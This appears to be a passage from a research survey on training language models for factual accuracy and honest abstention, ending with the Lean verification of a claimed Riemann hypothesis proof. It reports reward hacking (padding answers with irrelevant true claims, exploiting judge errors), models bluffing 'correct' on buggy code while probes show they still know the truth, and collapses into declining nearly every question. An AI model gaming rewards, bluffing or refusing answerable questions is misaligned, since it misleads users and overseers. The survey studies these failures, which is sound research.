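F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. W discourages an exploit seen in early experiments. In response to a question about who Leon Wildes was, the model output that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

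The table gives averages over the six sets. The win rate is how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
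| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose as their main model the version rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail. It still gave 23% more supported claims than the original model, probably because the adjusted precision already favours longer answers.

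But the relevance term is small. In the Curie example, padding raises the precision term from 0.73 to 0.90, while losing the relevance bonus would subtract only 0.10.

### No reward for an answer with a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. A language model compares the whole answer with the retrieved passages, without splitting it into claims. The Curie biography with two errors earns 0, and adding facts about Poland doesn't change that. Removing both errors raises the reward to 1.

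This reward can also favour answers that make fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, a one-claim answer is free of errors 90% of the time, but a ten-claim answer only 35%. A penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour limits this effect. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

With a suitable penalty, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% after training on a VeriScore reward. In biographies, the model mostly dropped false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

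On short questions, "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it gets a reward of 1. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". If only right answers were rewarded, all eight would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. With the binary reward, the "I don't know" gets an advantage of +0.875. *KARL* (2026) makes the general point that if abstaining gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, GRPO reinforces abstaining whenever a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers.

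Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Some of the shares were calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

| Response | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
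|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| "I don't know" | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

On GPQA, the trained model declined to answer some questions, which reduced its right answers by 4.6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 21.7. Declining at random would have removed about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the model can to some extent separate questions it would answer correctly from those it would not. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 48.2% before training, so training had not reduced the model's ability to answer the questions.

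A right answer and an abstention both earn 1, so a model that always declined would get a perfect score. Only the penalty for drifting discourages this. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, saw such a collapse when they retrained models with a related method, KnowRL. Its reward includes +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. A model with probability p of being right can expect 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from answering, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 2/3. In four training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions, but this did not happen in a run that followed the published recipe more closely.

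KnowRL's released model also shows how abstention can raise an accuracy score even as the number of right answers falls. Its accuracy on 500 short questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, in line with the published gain. But this measure leaves out questions the model declines. The released model declined 93% of the 500 questions, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

The binary reward did little harm to other skills. Across ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and code, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward and fell to 59.6 with the VeriScore reward. Most of that loss came from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests. The VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. Part of this stability comes from the researchers' rule of stopping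 training if any of the ten scores dropped by more than 10%.

### Using what the model already knows

Both of these rewards need documents during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do the retrieval beforehand. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and turn the supported ones into a checklist of about ten facts. They also train a verifier on supported and refuted claims, so that it can estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up. During reinforcement learning, the model gains reward for stating facts on the checklist, which the original model could already produce, and loses reward for adding claims that the verifier rates as doubtful.

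The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison reward, FActScore, is an older precision measure that checks claims against Wikipedia. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall on LongWiki is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%.

| Reward | Biographies: FActScore | LongWiki: precision | LongWiki: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
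| FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Learned verifier only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist and learned verifier | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Training with the learned verifier alone made the model's output precise but short on detail, and adding the checklist restored the detail. The combination improved on the FActScore reward in all three columns. However, the same judge model, using the same copy of Wikipedia, labelled the training claims and scored the biographies, so the comparison would not reveal any errors common to both steps. The learned verifier also misjudges one claim in six on a balanced test.

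Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, teach a model to grade its own reasoning before it answers. They used VeriScore to measure the share of supported claims in each step of a model's reasoning, and labelled the step "reliable" or "unreliable" accordingly. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The model learned by imitation to write the reasoning, the labels and the cautious answer, and the researchers then used a larger model to train smaller ones further. The labels influence what the model writes, since answers became longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter when they did the reverse.

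They also trained the same models with the VeriScore and binary rewards, so the rewards can be compared directly. These are averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of questions. Recall here compares the number of supported claims with a typical number for each set.

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| Binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% |
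| Reliability labels | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Reliability labels, then training from a larger model | 69.7% | 76.8% |

The reliability labels gave by far the highest precision, at some cost in detail.

### Gains that other researchers could not repeat

The two earlier rewards achieved surprisingly little in the last table. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that the VeriScore reward raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 48.3%, and the binary reward raised it to 54.2%. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the same model started at 30.7% and ended at 29.7% and 29.6% with these rewards. Luo and colleagues used a different judge, and they may not have tuned the earlier methods as carefully as their own.

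Amatya and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, retrained five factuality methods. For the method from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the published precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. In the reproduction it rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the answers contained fewer supported claims. But this run used about a tenth of the original training steps and changed only a small set of added weights, so it doesn't show that the full method fails. On a common benchmark, none of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one score inflated by one-word answers.

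The reproduction also confirmed that padding increases the reward, which rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. About two fifths of the long biographies contained such claims, whichever method had been used to train the model. When the prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision part of the reward for this answer was 0.93. Restoring the relevance term made no measurable difference in these short runs.

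### Support is not truth

Every reward and test described here depends on which documents the search finds. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against the web and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, because Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims the web had supported. This change was bigger than any training method produced. The Wikipedia article just didn't mention most of the other claims, which doesn't make them more doubtful.

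VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts it, as *BLEUBERI* (2025) explains, so a model can lose reward for a true but obscure fact. The binary reward, by contrast, penalises only contradictions, so a false claim can pass if it is obscure, and so can a claim too vague to refute, such as that someone "influenced many in the field". Undecided claims are common. When Li and colleagues checked about 693,000 claims by Qwen2.5-14B, the evidence supported 80%, refuted 4% and could not settle 17%.

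Documents can also be wrong. If most search results repeat a popular myth, a model gets more reward for repeating the myth than for correcting it. A page may also be out of date, or describe someone else with the same name.

The judge, VeriScore, adds its own errors. Two of the researchers behind the reproduction independently labelled 300 claims using the retrieved evidence, and they agreed on only 78% of them. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so its rejections were wrong much more often than its acceptances. They had to ignore their own knowledge, so the audit tested whether the evidence supported a claim, not whether the claim was true.

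A model can also learn to exploit the judge's errors during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this when a model judge graded medical and science answers against lists of criteria. A stronger judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Unlike the exact check on greatest common divisors, a document check has no guaranteed limit on its soundness error, since one false page or one misreading can let a false claim through. It is also incomplete, because it can't accept a true claim that the documents don't cover, however the claim is worded. These methods mainly train models to answer from memory, so the reader usually receives the claim without the passage that could support it, whereas a certificate accompanies its answer.

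## Experiments on honesty when only some answers can be checked

Suppose a model thinks its answer is 30% likely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, answering earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this scoring, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost 1 point, the model in this example would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points by answering, so it should decline.

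"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers teach models to guess when they optimise for scores that give no credit for "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Grading isn't the only cause of such errors, because a model fitted to error-free text will still get arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays before any later training.

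They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 would set the target at 67%.) Behavioural calibration is their term for answering exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated target.

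Developers have trained models with penalties of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which fixes the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

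### Fewer refusals after reinforcement learning

Ordinary RLVR has no such penalty, so by the same argument it should make models decline to answer less often. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only right answers, then asked it questions that have no answer. They prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, and the other three declined at most 1%.

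In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem also said that the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that condition the problem has many solutions, but a model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

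| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | MATH-500 solved | AMC 2023 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

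Three of the models learned to decline unanswerable math problems while still solving most of the problems they had solved before. The rise to 99% on factual questions is harder to interpret. All the answerable test questions were about math, so the rise could partly reflect a habit of declining any question that wasn't.

The mixture also doesn't reward a model for admitting that an answerable problem is too hard. If the model thinks a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, declining earns 0.1 on average. Answering earns 0.9 times the model's chance of solving the problem if it is answerable, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever that chance is above about 11%.

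### Confidence before and after training

Reinforcement learning may not be the only part of training that reduces abstention. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared related models on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and measured accuracy on the questions that all the models in a family attempted. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence. For example, if a model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 0.3.

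| Family | Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Original | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Trained to imitate reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Trained with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Original | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Trained to imitate reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
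| Qwen2.5, 32B | Trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In the Qwen models, almost all of the drop in abstention had occurred by the end of imitation training. But the imitated derivations came from DeepSeek-R1, so the tendency to abstain less may have started with R1's own reinforcement learning. R1 also attempted more questions than V3, but its calibration was better. Again, comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the reward. Tu and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a gain in accuracy also report the number of questions not attempted, accuracy on shared questions and a measure of calibration.

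In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems with GRPO and tracked its confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They also asked the model to state its confidence as a number, and trained it with two methods designed to improve calibration. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems. Overconfidence is the calibration error counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy.

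| Training | Confidence taken from | Right answers | Calibration error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| None | Stated number | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| GRPO | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

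Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO damages calibration, but their own figures are mixed. Calibration error fell on both measures because accuracy rose. Overconfidence increased for token probabilities but decreased for stated numbers. (By their printed formula, overconfidence could never exceed calibration error, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.)

The clearer loss is that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Before GRPO training, a right answer had higher token-based confidence than a wrong one about 80% of the time, and this fell to about 75% after training. For stated confidence, the figure fell from 61% to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

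RLCR, an earlier method, subtracts a penalty from the reward for a right answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals reduces accuracy, because an update that favours right answers also raises confidence when the model is already too confident. Their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although a rise in accuracy also narrows the gap between the two. Most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy comes from requiring the model to state its confidence. The GRPO model's accuracy fell to 57.4% under the same requirement, only 0.9 points above RLCR.

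The paper's own method, DCPO, trains accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its derivation and answer, then a confidence. The reward for being right applies only to the tokens of the derivation and answer, and a second reward applies only to the confidence. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the success rate in a group of attempts at the same problem and the attempt's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If three of eight attempts are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is (0.375 + 1)/2 = 0.69 for a right attempt and (0.375 + 0)/2 = 0.19 for a wrong one. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, DCPO solved 31.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO, and reduced calibration error from 0.393 to 0.223.

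### Rewarding a verdict that nobody checks

In all these experiments, the trainer knew the right answer to every question or knew that the question had no answer. But often a trainer can check only one of two possible answers. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, just as a formula can have a short certificate for "satisfiable" but not for "unsatisfiable".

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what reinforcement learning does when only some answers can be checked. Their model reads a short Python function and a description of what it should do, then answers "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. For example, one function should return the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d at each step, which is a + (n − 1)d, but it returns a + (n − 2)d. The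 input a = 1, n = 5, d = 2 is a valid counterexample because the function returns 7 and the right value is 9.

The model gets a reward of b for answering "correct" on any program, r for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that works, and 0 for answering "buggy" with one that doesn't. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is therefore a bluff that always gets b. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, answering "buggy" gets p · r on average, so honesty has the higher expected reward when p · r/b is above 1. With p = 0.66 and r = 1, setting b = 0.7 gives a ratio of 0.94 and favours the bluff, while b = 0.6 gives 1.1 and favours honesty.

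The difference in reward is small, but GRPO acts on it repeatedly. If three of eight attempts bluff and b = 0.7, the average reward is (3 · 0.7 + 5 · 0.66)/8 = 0.675. On average, the bluffs then have an advantage of +0.025 and the honest attempts have an advantage of −0.015. Individual groups vary by chance, but groups that contain both kinds of answer push the model towards bluffing on average.

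Bottman and Oblomkov define honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy when it always chooses its most probable token. This measures the model's outputs, not its intentions, and an answer counts as honest even if the model's counterexample doesn't work. A model that called every program buggy would score 100%, so they also report the share of correct programs that the model calls correct. A run survives if honesty ends at 60% or more and collapses if it ends at 20% or less.

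The researchers used two other tasks. In the first, the model receives facts and rules and has to decide whether a goal can be derived. For example, the facts might be p1 and p2, and the rules might be that p1 and p2 together give p3, and that p3 gives p4. The goal p4 is then derivable. If the second rule instead requires p6, which nothing supports, p4 is not derivable, and the certificate is the complete list of what can be derived, which is p1, p2 and p3. Both answers can have certificates, but the researchers rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, to imitate the situation with code. Honesty is the share of underivable goals that the model calls underivable.

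The second is school arithmetic, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves every advantage unchanged, because the group's average rises by the same amount. This gives b = λ for declining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. Dishonesty here means falsely claiming ignorance, so honesty is the share of problems the model answers, rightly or wrongly. Kalai and colleagues worry about the opposite fault, answering without knowing, and a high score on this measure is not evidence that a model avoids it.

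### Where honesty collapsed

The researchers measured p before training and ran each setting at several ratios of p · r to b. For some settings, they first "sharpened" the model by training it with rewards only for valid certificates, which raised p. The depth of a logic problem is the number of levels in its proof.

| Task and model | p before the run | Highest ratio at which every run collapsed | Lowest ratio at which every run survived |
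|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School arithmetic | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants. However, the gaps between the last two columns are wide, and most of these limits come from one or two runs. The experiments also used small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters), 30 to 200 training updates, synthetic logic problems and short programs, so the threshold does not yet explain why released models sometimes cheat on coding tests.

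The researchers also had tests that exposed every bug, but chose not to use them when rewarding the answer "correct", so each buggy program represents one that real tests would miss. If tests caught 80% of bugs and the model couldn't tell which ones, a bluff would earn only 0.2b on average, and a much smaller reward for counterexamples would be enough.

The arithmetic runs show that the effect of a penalty can be crude. With p = 0.701, the ratio is 1 at a threshold penalty of 2.34. At a quarter of the threshold, the model declined 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which a calibrated model would have kept answering. At 1.25 times the threshold, the model was more selective, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the rest.

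All these runs used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a step that can cancel the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one of eight attempts answers and the others decline. With the division, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Che and colleagues (2026), who showed that when few attempts answer, the division in effect trains the model to answer above 50% confidence, whatever target the developer intended. They add that *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* leaves out the division for this reason.

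### The pull of correct programs

Half the programs in training are correct. On these, "correct" earns b and "buggy" earns nothing, so training makes "correct" more probable. The effect spreads to buggy programs, because the model chooses between the same two words there. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition under which the next update can be expected to raise honesty:

p̃ · r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c)/(W_t · b).

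- p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, with most weight on programs about which the model is undecided.
- W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is about buggy and correct programs. A program that it calls buggy with probability h adds h(1 − h), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0 if the verdict never varies.
- c is how much more the right verdict earns on a correct program, which for code is b.
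- s is how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program.

They estimated s from the model's gradients, the directions in which updates move its weights. For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary p, honesty should rise from the start only if the ratio is above about 2.1.

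As training continues, the model settles on "correct" for nearly all correct programs. Its eight attempts then agree, so these programs contribute little to further updates and κ falls towards zero. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and recover later. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's honesty fell from 66% to 26% after 10 updates and to 0% after 30. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the reward had failed, but honesty had climbed back to 39% after 100 updates.

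In another run at the same ratio, the researchers left the correct programs out of training, and honesty rose to 92% after 10 updates. But by update 30 the model was calling every correct program buggy, though it had called 80% of them correct before training. The correct programs cause the early dip, but they also keep the model from answering "buggy" to everything.

### The race and the random control

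Below a ratio of 1, bluffing earns more reward at first, but the model also gets better at producing certificates. If p rises enough before the model stops making honest attempts, honesty recovers. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the starting p. The average reward was the same at the start, but producing better certificates did not increase it.

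On the depth-2 logic problems at a ratio of 0.95, each reward had four runs, each with the training data in a different order. With the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 updates. Meanwhile, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to about 1.07. Honesty ended at 1% or less in all four lottery runs. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two ended undecided, while every lottery run collapsed.

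The rise in p could also have come from the model attempting only easier problems. The researchers checked this by comparing each attempt with the original model's success on the same problem. Easier problems explained about 1 point of the 12-point rise, and real improvement explained the other 11.

Above the threshold, verdicts in the lottery runs also stayed honest. At a ratio of 3, the lottery run ended with 100% honest verdicts. However, only 77% of its certificates were valid, the same as before training, compared with 87% in the run with the checker. A generous reward was enough to keep the verdicts honest, but the model learned to justify them better only with the checker.

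The researchers also built a simulation of the race. For depth-3 problems at a ratio of 0.92, it gave each run with the checker a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. They recorded these predictions before the runs finished. None of the three runs with the checker survived, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with 0.2% or less for the three lottery runs.

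### Paying too much for honesty

The influence between the two kinds of program also runs the other way, so if the reward for saying "buggy" about buggy programs is very high, the model starts to say it about correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from the gradients that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. They trained each model once below this ratio and once above it.

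| Model | Ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

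At a ratio of 3, the coder was far more honest by the paper's definition, but its verdicts were less accurate overall than before training. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result from Cheng and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to stop a model from agreeing too readily with mathematical claims. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

### Generous first, then less

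Practice raises p, so a developer can start with a high ratio and lower it once the improved model would still be above the threshold. On depth-2 problems, the researchers trained at a ratio of 3 for 100 updates, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. By then p had reached 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 updates.

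On depth-3 problems, the generous phase was 200 updates of sharpening, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then used a reward that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92 and the sharpened model a ratio of 1.07. In three runs, the sharpened model's honesty never fell below 67%, and it ended at 78% to 82%. The original model, trained on this reward from the start, ended at 20% to 47%. The comparison is uneven in the schedule's favour, because the sharpened model had 360 updates in total and the original had only 160. The original's honesty was also still rising in two of its three runs.

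On these logic problems a developer wouldn't need the schedule, because rewarding only valid certificates kept honesty at 90% or more throughout. That wouldn't work for code, because the answer "correct" has no certificate and would never be rewarded.

### Reading the truth after a collapse

A model that stops saying "underivable" may have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable, or it may just have stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the depth-2 logic problems with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They fitted the probe to the original model, where it was 99% accurate, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one derivable and one underivable goal, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time.

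This is strong evidence that these models retained the information, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the collapse. It supports calling the answers a "bluff" in the sense that they contradicted a distinction still present inside the models. It doesn't show that the models used this distinction when they answered, or that they meant to deceive anyone.

The probe also would not have worked as an alarm without adjustment. Training had raised the scores of underivable goals past the cutoff that separated them from derivable goals in the original model. With that cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals as derivable, the same wrong answer that the models gave.

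## Observations of released models and of machine-checked proofs in use

Released models can show how models trained with checkable rewards behave outside small experiments, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of those rewards because the models also differ in size, data, training and instructions. Their greatest success so far is in mathematics, where a checker tested every step.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

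The zeta function is a function of complex numbers. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The trivial zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

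The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Yet the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

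The certification followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

### Whether the statement is the right one

Only the first question needs a mathematician's judgement. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the rest serve to prove it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. In words, it covers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

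- the zeta function is zero at s;
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2 and so on;
- s is not 1.

The definition states that the real part of any such s is 1/2. The second condition excludes the trivial zeros. The third excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

If n started at 1 instead of 0, the second condition would no longer exclude −2, a zero whose real part is not 1/2, so the statement would be false and have no valid proof. Similarly, Buzzard gives an example that states Fermat's Last Theorem for "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the definition covered only zeros with real part above 1, the statement would be true simply because no such zeros exist, and Lean would accept a short proof.

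This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement well before the proof existed, and experts had reviewed it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose an easier statement to prove.

Other theorems are harder to state. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence against a mistake that makes the statement false, but weak evidence against one that makes it too easy to prove.

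Sometimes the formal code doesn't cover a paper's main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, there are about 38 where the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

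### Whether Lean was right to accept it

To confirm that the code proved the intended statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code, and the two were identical. Sutherland also listed the axioms on which the results depend and found only Lean's three standard ones. This matters because a proof could use a hidden extra axiom to assume its conclusion.

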